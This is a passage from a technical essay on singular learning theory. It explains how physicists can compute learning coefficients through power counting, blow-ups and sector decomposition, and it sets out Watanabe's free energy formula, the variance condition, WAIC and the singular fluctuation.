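That assumption fails for $K = x^2y^2$, because the set $x^2y^2\le1$ extends infinitely far along both axes and has infinite area. The weights also aren't unique, since any pair that adds up to $1/2$ works. For example, one can shrink $x$ and $y$ equally, or shrink $x$ alone.

On the square from $-1$ to $1$ the integral has an exact answer. For fixed $x$, the integral over $y$ is $\sqrt{\pi/n}\;\mathrm{erf}(\sqrt n|x|)/|x|$, where $\mathrm{erf}$ is the error function, the integral of a Gaussian, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Setting $u = \sqrt n\,x$ leaves

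$$Z = 2\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}\int_0^{\sqrt n}\frac{\mathrm{erf}(u)}{u}\,du = \sqrt{\frac\pi n}\,\bigl(\log n + \gamma_E + 2\log 2\bigr),$$

up to exponentially small terms. Here $\gamma_E\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant, so the bracket is $\log n + 1.96$. The power of $n$ gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and the single logarithm gives $m=2$.

A quicker method avoids the error function by cutting off the Gaussian approximation that diverged for the $abx$ model. A cutoff at $|x| = c/\sqrt n$ gives $\sqrt{\pi/n}\,(\log n - 2\log c)$. The choice of $c$ changes only the constant term, so even a crude cutoff gives the correct $\lambda$ and $m$.

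The logarithm makes the asymptotic values slow to appear. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives

$$\langle nK\rangle = \frac12 - \frac{1}{\log n + 1.96}.$$

At $n = 10{,}000$ the mean of $nK$ is about 0.41, so estimating $\lambda = 1/2$ by averaging the energy would give a value almost a fifth too low, even with perfect sampling. The mean comes within 0.01 of $1/2$ only when $n$ exceeds $10^{42}$. The posterior concentrates just as slowly at the crossing. The square $|x|,|y|\le0.1$ makes up 1 per cent of the area and holds about 18 per cent of the posterior weight at $n=10{,}000$ and 42 per cent at a million.

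The same energy function occurs in a magnet. In *Geometrically frustrated antiferromagnets*, Chalker (2009) considers a cluster of four spins whose energy is proportional to the square of their total spin, so any arrangement that sums to zero is a ground state. Moessner and Chalker note in *Low-temperature properties of classical, geometrically frustrated antiferromagnets* that if the spins can turn only in a plane, they must form two antiparallel pairs in a ground state. The angle $\alpha$ between the pairs is free, and varying it traces out a valley. When all four spins lie along one line, they can pair off in two ways, so two valleys cross there. Small displacements $p$ and $q$ of the two sets of parallel spins produce a total spin $q^2-p^2 = (q-p)(q+p)$ along the line. With $x=q-p$ and $y=q+p$, the energy is $x^2y^2$ plus one ordinary quadratic mode.

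In the quadratic approximation, Chalker finds that the probability of $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/\sin\alpha$, which is not integrable at the collinear arrangements. The quartic terms cut off the divergence at a scale set by the temperature, and as the temperature goes to zero, all the probability concentrates on collinear states. Physicists call this order by disorder because thermal fluctuations favor the ordered states.

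It does not happen for spins that can point in any direction in space. Chalker derives this from the angular distribution, but it also follows from power counting. For these spins, the displacements $p$ and $q$ have two components each, so $(q^2-p^2)^2$ is a quartic in four variables and power counting at the crossing gives $4\times\frac14 = 1$. Ordinary points of the valley give $1/2$, so they hold nearly all the volume. For planar spins both counts are $1/2$, and the tie produces the logarithm.

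With more valleys through a point the crossing wins outright. For $K = x^2y^2(x+y)^2$, power counting gives $2/6 = 1/3$, below the $1/2$ of each separate valley. The arms of the set $K\le1$ are now thin enough for its area to be finite, so no logarithm appears and the multiplicity is 1. (The slides by Pepin Lehalleur print 3, evidently a slip.)

### Where power counting goes wrong

The loss $K = (y-x^2)^2$ on the same square has learning coefficient $1/2$, because its minima form a smooth parabola and the loss grows quadratically away from it. The substitution $u = y-x^2$, whose Jacobian is 1, shows this by turning the loss into $u^2$, which does not depend on $x$. Power counting incorrectly gives $3/4$, since multiplying $y$ by $t^{1/2}$ and $x$ by $t^{1/4}$ multiplies $K$ by $t$.

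To see what went wrong, write $x = n^{-1/4}X$ and $y = n^{-1/2}Y$. Then

$$Z = n^{-3/4}\int\!\!\int e^{-(Y-X^2)^2}\,dX\,dY,$$

and the integral over $Y$ is $\sqrt\pi$ at every $X$ away from the ends. Since $X$ runs from $-n^{1/4}$ to $n^{1/4}$, the double integral grows as $2\sqrt\pi\,n^{1/4}$, and $Z\approx2\sqrt{\pi/n}$. Power counting describes the neighbourhood of the origin, whereas the volume lies along the whole parabola.

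If $K$ is at most a constant times $t$ on a box with sides $t^{a_i}$, that box is part of the low-loss set, so the set's volume is at least of order $t^{a_1+\dots+a_d}$. Every consistent scaling around a best parameter therefore gives an upper bound on $\lambda$. Proving that the bound is exact also requires showing that the rest of the low-loss set has no larger volume.

Recentring, as in $u = y-x^2$, also simplifies the calculation for the three-parameter network with $K = (ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$, where Watanabe used four patches to find $\lambda = 3/4$. Replacing $c$ with $u = ab+c$, again with Jacobian 1, turns the loss into $u^2+a^2b^4$. The $u$ integral contributes $1/2$. The remaining term is quadratic in $a$ and quartic in $b$, and the flatter direction, $b$, determines its contribution of $1/4$. The sum is $\lambda = 3/4$.

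The cusp, $K = (y^2-x^3)^2$, shows the opposite failure. Counting flat directions gives $1/2$, which is correct only on the smooth part of the curve. At the sharp point, the loss scales properly if $x$ has weight $1/6$ and $y$ has weight $1/4$, which sum to $5/12$. This time the rescaled integral converges, because far out along the curve the valley's width shrinks as $X^{-3/2}$ in the rescaled coordinate $X$, and that has a finite integral. So $\lambda = 5/12$ and $m=1$. This agrees with the coefficient of $5/6$ that Pepin Lehalleur lists for $x^2-y^3$, since squaring a function halves its coefficient.

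Convergence is slow here as well. The valley's contribution is smaller than the cusp's by a factor of $n^{-1/12}$, so halving the correction takes 4,096 times as much data. An experimenter with a realistic sample would probably measure something between the two values.

The set of functions that a network can represent can also have cusps. A curve that crosses itself in function space doesn't change the learning coefficient, because two separate parameter values give the same function and $K$ is quadratic near each of them. A cusp does change it. If one parameter $w$ moves the function along $(w^2,w^3)$ and the true function is at the cusp, then $K = w^4+w^6$ and the coefficient is $1/4$ instead of $1/2$.

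*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a general version for networks with polynomial activations, excluding functions that a degenerate setting of the weights can produce. Let $d$ be the number of parameters minus the number of continuous symmetries. Where the map from weights to functions has rank $d$, a change of coordinates turns it into a linear projection. If the rank is $d$ at every real parameter that computes the true function, then $\lambda = d/2$. Where the rank drops to $r<d$, $\lambda$ is at most $(d+r)/4$. The coordinate change generalizes the substitution $u=y-x^2$ and requires only the constant-rank theorem from calculus.

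### A blow-up by hand

Algebraic geometers combine the two moves, rescaling and recentring, into a systematic procedure. Its basic step is the blow-up. For $K = x^2+y^2$, set

$$x = u,\qquad y = uv .$$

The new coordinates are the horizontal position $u$ and the slope $v$ of the line from the origin. The loss becomes $u^2(1+v^2)$ and the area element becomes $|u|\,du\,dv$. For $|v| \le 1$, the factor $1+v^2$ lies between 1 and 2, so it doesn't affect the exponents. The loss then behaves like $u^2$, and the volume where it is below $t$ grows as $\int_0^{\sqrt t}u\,du$, which is proportional to $t$. So $\lambda = 1$, which is $d/2$ for two parameters. Steeper lines need a second patch with $x$ and $y$ exchanged, which gives the same answer.

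A physicist would have used polar coordinates. The blow-up is nearly the same change of variables, but it uses a slope instead of an angle so that everything remains a polynomial. In the new coordinates, the origin becomes the whole line $u=0$, with one point for each direction of approach.

When the loss and the density are products of powers, $\lambda$ is the smallest $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, as before. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) explains that this is because $K^{-s}$ is integrable only when $h_j-2k_js>-1$ for every coordinate. Some networks already have this form. Graziani considers a network with one hidden unit whose activation raises its input to the power $r\ge2$, so the network computes $b\,a^r x^r$. If the true function is zero, the loss is proportional to $b^2a^{2r}$ and $\lambda = 1/(2r)$. If it is any other function the network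 can represent, $\lambda = 1/2$.

The cusp needs three blow-ups. Start from $f = y^2-x^3$, whose square is the loss.

1. Set $y = xv$. Then $f = x^2(v^2-x)$, with density $|x|$.
2. Set $x = vz$. Then $f = z^2v^3(v-z)$, with density $|z|v^2$.
3. Set $z = vq$. Then $f = v^6q^2(1-q)$, with density $v^4|q|$.

The loss is now $v^{12}q^4(1-q)^2$. The coordinate $v$ gives $(4+1)/12 = 5/12$ and $q$ gives $(1+1)/4 = 1/2$. The factor $(1-q)^2$, which is the smooth part of the curve, vanishes at $q=1$, away from both axes. Substituting $r = q-1$ there gives $1/2$ again. The omitted patches give no value smaller than $5/12$.

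Multiplying the substitutions together gives $x = v^2q$ and $y = v^3q$. The exponents 2 and 3 are in the same ratio as the weights $1/6$ and $1/4$ from power counting. One rescaling with the right weights can replace the three blow-ups, but the blow-ups don't require guessing the weights.

Resolution of singularities repeats this process until the loss is a plain product near every point. After each rescaling, we find the places where it still isn't one, recentre there and rescale again. Statisticians do this by hand on small models. Kurumadani, for example, takes a model with three parameters, holds one fixed, changes coordinates in the other two because the first derivatives with respect to them are proportional, and then blows up the origin twice. By Hironaka's theorem, there is always a sequence of blow-ups that completes the resolution.

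### Physicists who already do this

Particle physicists predict the outcomes of collisions by adding up Feynman diagrams, and each closed loop in a diagram requires an integral over an unobserved momentum. Many of these integrals diverge, so physicists usually work in $4-2\varepsilon$ dimensions, where the divergences become poles in $\varepsilon$, and then extract the coefficients of the poles. In a standard form, the integral runs over parameters $x_j\ge0$, and the integrand is a product of polynomials raised to powers that depend on $\varepsilon$. The difficulty arises where several parameters go to zero together.

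Sector decomposition separates such overlapping singularities. For two parameters one cuts the unit square along its diagonal. In the triangle $x_1>x_2$ one substitutes $x_2 = x_1x_2'$, which stretches the triangle back into a square and contributes a Jacobian $x_1$. The other triangle gets the mirror-image substitution. These are the two patches of the blow-up above, restricted to positive coordinates, and Bogner and Weinzierl (2008), in *Blowing up Feynman integrals*, explain the name by the line that replaces the origin. One repeats the step until each polynomial is a single power product times a factor with a non-zero constant term. The poles then come from

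$$\int_0^1 x^{a+b\varepsilon}\,dx = \frac{1}{a+1+b\varepsilon}.$$

After resolution, the zeta function of singular learning theory contains the same integral, $\int_0^1u^{h+2ks}\,du = 1/(h+1+2ks)$, which has a pole at $s = -(h+1)/(2k)$. Calculating a two-loop diagram by sector decomposition is therefore much like calculating a learning coefficient.

The first automated version, by Thomas Binoth and Gudrun Heinrich, could run forever. Bogner and Weinzierl (2007), in *Resolution of singularities for multi-loop integrals*, give an example with three parameters, $P = x_1x_3^2+x_2^2+x_2x_3$. The algorithm may rescale $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, and in the sector where $x_2 = x_1x_2'$ the result is $x_1$ times the original polynomial with $x_2$ and $x_3$ exchanged. The next step can undo the exchange, so the cycle can repeat.

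Bogner and Weinzierl's solution comes from a game that Hironaka devised to illustrate resolution. Each monomial of the polynomial is a point whose coordinates are its exponents. Player A names a set of variables, player B picks one variable from the set, and the exponents change as they would under the corresponding rescaling. A wins if, after finitely many moves, one monomial divides all the others. Each of B's choices gives a different sector, and the calculation has to cover every sector, so A needs a strategy that wins whatever B does. Bogner and Weinzierl programmed three such strategies, two from the mathematical literature and one modelled on a published proof. Each strategy is certain to win because every move makes a list of numbers smaller in dictionary order, and the list can't keep getting smaller for ever.

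The strategies that are guaranteed to stop take more computing time. For the planar double box, a two-loop diagram, the three safe strategies produced 755, 586 and 586 sectors, while a heuristic that hasn't been proven to stop produced 293. Bogner and Weinzierl recommend trying the heuristic first and switching to a safe strategy if it doesn't stop. *D = 5 maximally supersymmetric Yang-Mills theory diverges at six loops* (2012) notes that the guaranteed algorithms tend to produce a number of regions exponential in the number of variables. This growth is discouraging for applying them to a network with a million weights.

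The polynomials may also vanish only on the boundary of the integration region, not inside it. The losses $x^2+y^2$ and $x^2y^2$ meet this condition once one cuts the square into quadrants, but $(y-x^2)^2$ and the squared cusp vanish along curves through the interior. The game has no move for recentring, and its guarantee does not cover these two losses. Most neural networks fail the condition too, because their excess loss is an average of squares, and the quantities inside the squares can cancel anywhere, as $ab+c$ did.

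Physicists run into the same cancellations when they study collisions in which one energy scale is much smaller than the others. They approximate the integral by adding up contributions from regions, which are the different ways the parameters can scale with the small ratio. If all terms of the relevant polynomial have the same sign, the regions can be read off its Newton polytope, the convex shape that the exponents span. Terms of opposite sign can cancel, but *Hidden Region Finder* (Gardi, 2026) explains that the polytope doesn't record signs. Ignoring the signs also gave the wrong answer of $3/4$ for the parabola, since $y^2-2x^2y+x^4$ and $y^2+x^4$ have the same polytope.

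The repairs are the same too. The program in *Expansion by regions* (2012) splits the integration domain and changes variables to remove opposite signs. It warns the user when this fails, because it may then have missed some regions. *Identifying regions in wide-angle scattering via graph-theoretical approaches* (2023) still called a systematic choice of variables an open challenge, especially for diagrams with several loops. *Dissecting polytopes* (2024) cuts the polytope along the cancellation and finds one hidden region in each of a set of three-loop diagrams. Gardi's algorithm searches for the cancelling factors, then works out the scaling. It handles curved cancellations, which linear changes of variables cannot remove, but so far only for massless particles inside the loops. He writes that no known procedure finds the complete set of regions in general, and that leaving out even one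 makes the expansion wrong.

### What is missing

Without any algebraic geometry, a physicist can calculate $\lambda$ for isolated minima, smooth valleys, simple crossings and cusps, and with luck for a small network such as Watanabe's. The $x^2y^2$ integral also gives the constant term of the free energy, which $\lambda$ and $m$ leave out. Physicists seem to have good reason not to fear algebraic geometry, since blow-ups are a systematic version of the rescalings used in power counting, and physicists who use sector decomposition are already doing algebraic geometry.

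A scaling that works gives only an upper bound on $\lambda$, with no guarantee that nothing has been overlooked. One therefore has to examine the singularities point by point, as *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) puts it. In two dimensions one can draw the curve and look. With many parameters a physicist may well miss the worst point, and the answer will then be too high with nothing in the calculation to show it. Mathematicians supply this guarantee for one family of models at a time, and *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) lists seventeen papers on the subject.

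Scaling also doesn't prove the formula for random data, because every integral here used the averaged loss. Watanabe's proof controls the noise of an actual sample by working in resolved coordinates, where the averaged loss is a product of powers. The proof only requires that such coordinates exist, and Hironaka's theorem shows that they do for every analytic loss, including those of networks far too large to resolve by hand.

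## Watanabe's free energy for random data, and what resolution of singularities does in it

In his 2024 review for physicists, Watanabe argues that their usual method, perturbation theory, fails because a learner has only one sample and that sample is random. Perturbation theory starts from an exactly solvable quadratic energy and treats everything else, including noise, as a correction. If a model has layers or hidden variables, its random Hamiltonian has singularities, and no quadratic perturbation can express it. Watanabe concludes that algebraic methods are necessary.

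The noise is the stronger reason for Watanabe's use of algebra. The averaged loss alone doesn't justify it, because rescaling and recentring gave $\lambda$ for several losses with no quadratic part.

### Noise that depends on the direction of approach

Write $f(x,w) = \log\,[p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)]$ for the excess loss on a single data point. Its average over the true distribution is $K(w)$, and its average over the sample is the empirical excess loss $K_n(w) = L_n(w) - L_n(w_0)$. Then

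$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) - \log\int e^{-nK_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw ,$$

so the first term of the free-energy formula is exact, and only the integral remains.

Far from the best parameters, $nK$ grows in proportion to $n$ but the noise in $nK_n$ grows only as $\sqrt n$, so these parameters contribute an amount of order $e^{-\sqrt n}$ or less, which is negligible next to any power of $n$. Close to the best parameters, the noise is comparable to $nK$. If the model contains the truth, the variance of $f$ there is about $2K$, so the noise in $nK_n$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2nK}$. Where $K$ is about $1/n$, both $nK$ and the noise are of order 1.

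To compare them everywhere, divide the noise by $\sqrt K$:

$$\eta_n(w) = \sqrt n\,\frac{K(w)-K_n(w)}{\sqrt{K(w)}}, \qquad nK_n = nK - \sqrt{nK}\;\eta_n .$$

At the best parameters, this ratio is zero divided by zero. In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (2007) identifies this as the obstacle that resolution of singularities removes.

A regular model already has the problem in a mild form. Let $y = ax_1 + bx_2$ plus unit noise, with both true slopes zero and uncorrelated inputs of mean square 2. Then $K = a^2+b^2$ and

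$$\eta_n = \xi_1\cos\theta + \xi_2\sin\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of $(a,b)$ from the origin. The sample fixes the two numbers $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, which are Gaussian with variance 2. Approach the origin along different lines and $\eta_n$ tends to different values. But a physicist would never notice, because completing the square absorbs the noise into a small shift of the well.

Now suppose the three-parameter network with $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$ has output $(ab+c)x_1 + ab^2x_2$. The formula for $\eta_n$ is the same, but with $\tan\theta = ab^2/(ab+c)$. The loss vanishes on the $a$ axis and on the $b$ axis, and near every point of either axis $\theta$ takes every value. No shift of $a$, $b$ and $c$ absorbs the noise. The central limit theorem holds at each parameter value separately, but the integral runs over all of them at once. $\eta_n$ has no limit as the parameters approach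 the zeros of $K$, where the posterior concentrates.

### Hironaka's theorem and the random field

Hironaka's theorem supplies coordinates in which the ratio does have a limit. For every analytic function $K \ge 0$ on a compact parameter space, there is an analytic map $w = g(u)$ from a compact piece of a $d$-dimensional manifold, covered by finitely many coordinate patches. In each patch, $K(g(u))$ has the product form described earlier, $u^{2k} = \prod_j u_j^{2k_j}$, and the prior density times the Jacobian is a positive function times $|u^h|$. The map is one-to-one wherever $K$ is positive, but a line or surface of points $u$ can map to a single best parameter. As before, $\lambda$ is the smallest ratio $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ in any patch, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that share it within one patch. A given loss has many such maps, but they all give the same $\lambda$ and $m$,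 because both numbers are determined by the largest pole of the zeta function and its order, and the zeta function is defined without the map. If the prior has zeros or the parameter space has a boundary, Watanabe resolves the functions that describe them together with $K$.

For the three-parameter network, one of the four patches in the Watanabe paper of 2012 keeps $a$ and $b$ and replaces $c$ by a coordinate $s$ through $c = ab(bs-1)$. Then $ab+c = ab^2s$, the loss is $a^2b^4(1+s^2)$ and the Jacobian is $|a|b^2$. The coordinate $a$ gives $(1+1)/2 = 1$ and $b$ gives $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$. Solving for the new coordinate shows what it is:

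$$s = \frac{ab+c}{ab^2} = \frac1{\tan\theta}.$$

The noise depended on the direction, which is given by $s$. Up to a sign, $\eta_n$ in this patch equals $(s\xi_1+\xi_2)/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, which is smooth everywhere, including where the loss is zero. The substitution was chosen to simplify the averaged loss, but it also makes the noise smooth.

This happens in general under one condition, which Watanabe calls relatively finite variance. There must be a constant $c_0>0$ such that, near the best parameters,

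$$\mathbb{E}[f(X,w)] \ge c_0\,\mathbb{E}[f(X,w)^2].$$

The left side is $K$. In the new coordinates the mean square of $f$ is therefore at most a constant times $u^{2k}$, so $f$ vanishes at least as fast as $u^k$. An analytic function that does this is divisible by $u^k$, and so $f(x,g(u)) = u^k a(x,u)$ with $a$ analytic in $u$. Dividing the noise by $u^k$ now causes no trouble, and

$$nK_n(g(u)) = n\,u^{2k} - \sqrt n\,u^k\,\xi_n(u), \qquad \xi_n(u) = \frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(u^k - a(X_i,u)\bigr).$$

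The random field $\xi_n$ has mean zero at every $u$. The algebra is finished at this point, and as $n$ grows, $\xi_n$ converges in distribution to a Gaussian random field by a version of the central limit theorem for random functions.

### Summing over the patches

The rest is the density-of-states calculation with an extra term in the exponent. In each patch one groups the points by $t = nu^{2k}$, as before. A patch whose own smallest ratio is $\lambda'$, shared by $m'$ coordinates, contributes an amount of order $n^{-\lambda'}(\log n)^{m'-1}$. For the three-parameter network, two patches contribute terms of order $1/n$ and $(\log n)/n$, and the other two contribute terms of order $n^{-3/4}$, which win. Keeping only the winning patches gives

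$$\int e^{-nK_n}\varphi\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{(\log n)^{m-1}}{n^\lambda}\int du^*\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}\,e^{-t+\sqrt t\,\xi_n(u)}\,dt .$$

The measure $du^*$ is supported on the most singular part of the set of best parameters. The noise term changes sign where $u^k$ is negative. Taking minus the logarithm turns the prefactor into $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ and the double integral into the remainder $R_n$.

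It remains to show that $R_n$ doesn't grow. Since $|\sqrt t\,\xi| \le (t+\xi^2)/2$, the double integral lies between $c_1 e^{-M/2}$ and $c_2 e^{M/2}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed positive constants and $M$ is the largest value of $\xi_n^2$. The limiting field is bounded, so $M$ has a limiting distribution and $R_n$ stays bounded in probability.

In the $abx$ model, if $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=2$ and the true slope is zero, then $K = a^2b^2$ and $\xi$ is a single Gaussian random variable with variance 2, the same at every parameter. Grouping the parameters by their slope $ab$ gives $R_n \to -\xi^2/4$ plus a constant from the prior. On average the noise lowers the free energy by half a nat, as it does for the Gaussian mean.

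The field also explains why the formula contains the sample loss at $w_0$ rather than the loss of the best fit, which the BIC uses. The minimum of $t-\sqrt t\,\xi$ over $t$ is $-\xi^2/4$, so the loss of the best fit is lower than the loss at $w_0$ by a quarter of the largest squared value of the field. In a regular model that contains the truth, this difference averages $d/2$. Watanabe pointed out in 2012 that it is much larger in a singular model, because the maximum runs over the whole set of best parameters, so the formula should not use the best-fit loss.

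The remainder limits what the formula can predict. Two regions of parameter space have different remainders, and at moderate $n$ this difference can outweigh a small difference in $\lambda\log n$. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician told Filan that the unknown lower-order terms left doubt about whether phase transitions would occur at all, even in toy systems.

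### When the variance condition fails

The variance condition holds automatically if the model is regular or contains the truth. Otherwise it can fail and has to be assumed. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls this assumption renormalisability.

Here is an example small enough to do by hand. Let the data be points in the plane, Gaussian with unit variance around $(0,1)$, and let the model place its mean on the parabola $(w, w^2/2)$. The true mean lies at the centre of curvature of the parabola's tip, so the squared distance to the curve is $1 + w^4/4$. The averaged excess loss is then $K = w^4/8$, and $\lambda = 1/4$. But sideways noise in the data pushes the fit along the curve at first order in $w$:

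$$nK_n \approx \frac{n w^4}8 - \sqrt n\,\xi\,w ,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance 1. The two terms balance at $w$ of order $n^{-1/6}$, where both are of order $n^{1/3}$. The free energy therefore contains a negative term proportional to $n^{1/3}$. At $n = 10{,}000$ this term is about $-17$ nats on average, and $\tfrac14\log n$ is 2.3. The mean loss is the same quartic well as in a model that obeys the condition, so nothing in $K$ gives a warning.

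Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) study a different failure in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. The true function is a flat-topped hump, and the model is a single sigmoid $\sigma(ax+b)$, which can match only one edge. The two best parameters, $(5.13, 7.71)$ and $(-5.13, 7.71)$, have equal loss but represent different functions. At the second, $f$ averages to zero but its square does not, which violates the condition.

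On any real sample, one of the two fits better by chance. The difference in $nL_n$ is of order $\sqrt n$, so almost all the posterior goes to the better fit. Nagayasu and Watanabe show that this chance advantage lowers the free energy by $\mu\sqrt n$ on average, where $\mu>0$ comes from the average of the larger of two Gaussian variables. The two logarithmic terms keep their form, but their coefficients are now averages of each region's $\lambda$ and $m$, weighted by how often that region fits better. Watanabe's formula still holds within each region. To this order, the generalisation loss is $L(w_0) - \mu/(2\sqrt n)$, which is below that of any single parameter. The reduction comes from the rare data sets, a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$, on which the two fits nearly tie and the posterior mixes them into a prediction that no single sigmoid can make.

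Without analyticity, a learning coefficient may not exist. Watanabe's 2007 paper mentions a prior that behaves as $e^{-1/w^2}$ near the only best parameter, $w=0$. With $K=w^2$, the partition function is exactly $\sqrt{\pi/n}\,e^{-2\sqrt n}$ (up to normalisation), so the free energy grows as $2\sqrt n$ and there is no learning coefficient. Networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, are only piecewise analytic. Pepin Lehalleur says the practical solution is to pretend that everything is close enough to analytic, which seems to work well empirically.

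### A derivation for experimental physicists

A physicist would like a shorter route. In a blog post, *A short ‘derivation’ of Watanabe’s Free Energy Formula*, Wuschel Schulz gives one and rates its thoroughness as that of an experimental physics lecture. It reaches the right $\lambda\log n$ and $(m-1)\log\log n$ in about a page. It assumes the following:

1. For a large data set one may replace the negative log-likelihood by $n$ times its average.
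2. A blow-up always supplies coordinates in which the leading term of the loss is a product of even powers.
3. In the same coordinates one may replace the prior by its leading term.
4. It is enough to integrate each coordinate from 0 to 1.

Schulz next takes a Laplace transform and a Mellin transform (an integral against a power of the variable), and groups the coordinates whose ratios agree. Reversing the transforms with the residue theorem then gives $m-1$ powers of $\log n$ for a ratio shared by $m$ coordinates.

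The fourth assumption puzzled Schulz, who asked readers about it. One reader replied that the powers are even, so the integral can be taken over half the range and doubled, and that a positive prior does not affect the leading behaviour. The second assumption is Hironaka's theorem, which Schulz quotes as a fact, as most users of singular learning theory do.

The first assumption is the weak one. For the parabola, the derivation gives $\tfrac14\log n$ and misses the much larger term of order $n^{1/3}$. Schulz recovers the theorem's answer when the variance condition holds, but the argument never uses that condition, so we can't tell from it when the answer is wrong.

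### What averaging over the data first gets right

Physicists have two ways to remove disorder before doing the hard integral, and they fail in different ways here. Averaging the energy, as Schulz and Balasubramanian do, gives $\lambda$ and $m$ from the volume of low-loss parameters. It also gives an upper bound on the average free energy, as it did for Balasubramanian's razor, so the corrections in the parabola and the hump are both negative.

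Averaging the partition function, which spin-glass theorists call the annealed approximation, does much worse at $\beta=1$. The marginal likelihood integrates to 1 over data sets, so dividing it by the true density of the data and averaging gives 1 for every $n$. The annealed free energy is therefore $nS$, the entropy of the data, with no $\log n$ term.

At lower $\beta$ the annealed average is useful after all. Suppose that the model contains the truth and that the log-likelihood ratio has no extreme tails. Near the true parameters the mean square of $f$ is about $2K$, so

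$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta nK_n(w)}\bigr] \approx e^{-n\beta(1-\beta)K(w)} .$$

Averaging the partition function thus also gives $\lambda\log n$ as a lower bound on the average free energy. The upper and lower bounds differ by the constant $\lambda\log\frac1{1-\beta}$, which is $0.69\,\lambda$ at $\beta = 1/2$. For every $\beta<1$, a physicist who accepts the volume law can therefore find the average free energy up to a constant without using a random field. The gap diverges as $\beta$ approaches 1, the case of ordinary Bayesian inference.

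Neither shortcut gives the distribution of $R_n$. Averaging the energy also removes overfitting, because a learner that uses the averaged loss has the same error on training data as on new data.

### Why the errors need a second constant

Overfitting brings in the singular fluctuation $\nu$. Watanabe defines it through the posterior variance of the log-likelihood of single data points:

$$\nu(\beta) = \frac\beta2\lim_{n\to\infty} n\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{V}_w[\log p(X_i|w)]\bigr],$$

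where $\mathbb{V}_w$ is the variance over the tempered posterior. Let $T_n$ be the training error, which is the same comparison between truth and prediction as the generalisation error $G_n$, but averaged over the sample. To order $1/n$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = L(w_0)-S+\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu}\beta+\nu\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T_n] = L(w_0)-S+\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu}\beta-\nu\right).$$

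At $\beta=1$ the test error exceeds its lowest possible value by $\lambda/n$, and the training error differs from that value by $(\lambda-2\nu)/n$. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as controlling the free energy and generalisation, and $\nu$ as controlling the gap between test and training error.

The integral over $t$ shows why $\lambda$ cannot do both. Draw one parameter at random from the posterior. Its excess loss on new data is $t/n$, and on the training data it is $(t-\sqrt t\,\xi)/n$. Integrating by parts in $t$ gives, for any field $\xi$ whatever,

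$$2\langle t\rangle - \langle\sqrt t\,\xi\rangle = \frac{2\lambda}\beta ,$$

where the brackets are posterior averages. It is a relative of the virial theorem, and it fixes the sum of the two excess losses. The difference between them is $\langle\sqrt t\,\xi\rangle/n$, which measures how far the posterior has shifted towards parameters where the noise happens to lower the training loss. Its average is $2\nu/n$, and scaling alone says nothing about it.

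In a regular model that contains the truth, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are both $d/2$, so nobody needs two names. They come apart for $y = w^2x$ with zero true slope. There $\lambda = 1/4$, and integrating numerically over the noise gives $\nu\approx0.17$. The test error is $0.25/n$ and the training error about $-0.09/n$, compared with $0.5/n$ and $-0.5/n$ for a regular model with one parameter. The parameter $w^2$ can't go negative, so half of all samples offer the learner almost nothing to overfit. (Physicists have also read $\nu$ as a heat capacity.)

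Because $\nu$ is a posterior variance, one can estimate it without knowing the true distribution. Adding the functional variance to the training loss gives WAIC, Watanabe's estimate of the test loss. His 2007 experiment fitted a linear map from six inputs to six outputs through a layer of hidden units, with 500 samples and a true map of rank 3. With six hidden units the model has 72 weights, for which the regular-model formula predicts a test error of 0.072, while the exact learning coefficient predicts 0.034. Averaged over 25 data sets, the measured error was 0.035, and WAIC, computed from the training data, gave 0.031. For each number of hidden units from three to six, the measured error was 3 to 5 per cent above the theoretical prediction.

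### How much algebra the four jobs require

The proof gives the conditions under which the formula holds and explains what its remainder means, but a physicist can learn both from the random field without any algebraic geometry. The proof does not help calculate $\lambda$ for a new network, because it never constructs the coordinates it relies on.

Watanabe calls algebra necessary for proving the formula, and he is right in a narrow sense. The proof uses one theorem from algebraic geometry, resolution of singularities, and uses it once, to ensure that $K$ and the noise factorise together. A physicist can quote that theorem without being able to prove it. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) takes the power-product form as given and uses probabilistic arguments to derive bounds on the marginal likelihood at finite $n$. Without the theorem, one can still treat particular models, since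 recentring also handles the noise in the three-parameter network, but one has no general result.

Measuring $\lambda$ is the part of the theory that depends least on resolution of singularities. At inverse temperature $\beta$ the exponent in the last integral becomes $-t+\sqrt{\beta t}\,\xi$. Watanabe's 2012 method for estimating $\lambda$ samples at $\beta = 1/\log n$, which is about 0.11 for 10,000 data points. The noise term is then small enough to expand in, and the leading term of the average energy above $nL_n(w_0)$ is $\lambda\log n$. The method doesn't require the resolved coordinates, but the guarantee that the number it estimates is the learning coefficient still depends on the variance condition.

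## Two heat capacities: LaMont and Wiggins, and Plummer

Lowering $\beta$ when sampling a posterior amounts to heating it, and a system's heat capacity describes its response to heating. Two groups of papers use this idea to interpret Watanabe's constants thermodynamically, but they get different answers because they vary the temperature differently. The physicists Colin LaMont and Paul Wiggins treat the sample size as the inverse temperature, and their heat capacity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Sean Plummer keeps the data fixed, varies $\beta$, and identifies the heat capacity with the singular fluctuation $\nu$. The first result holds, though one example is doubtful. A Gaussian integral is enough to show that the second does not.

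### Equipartition

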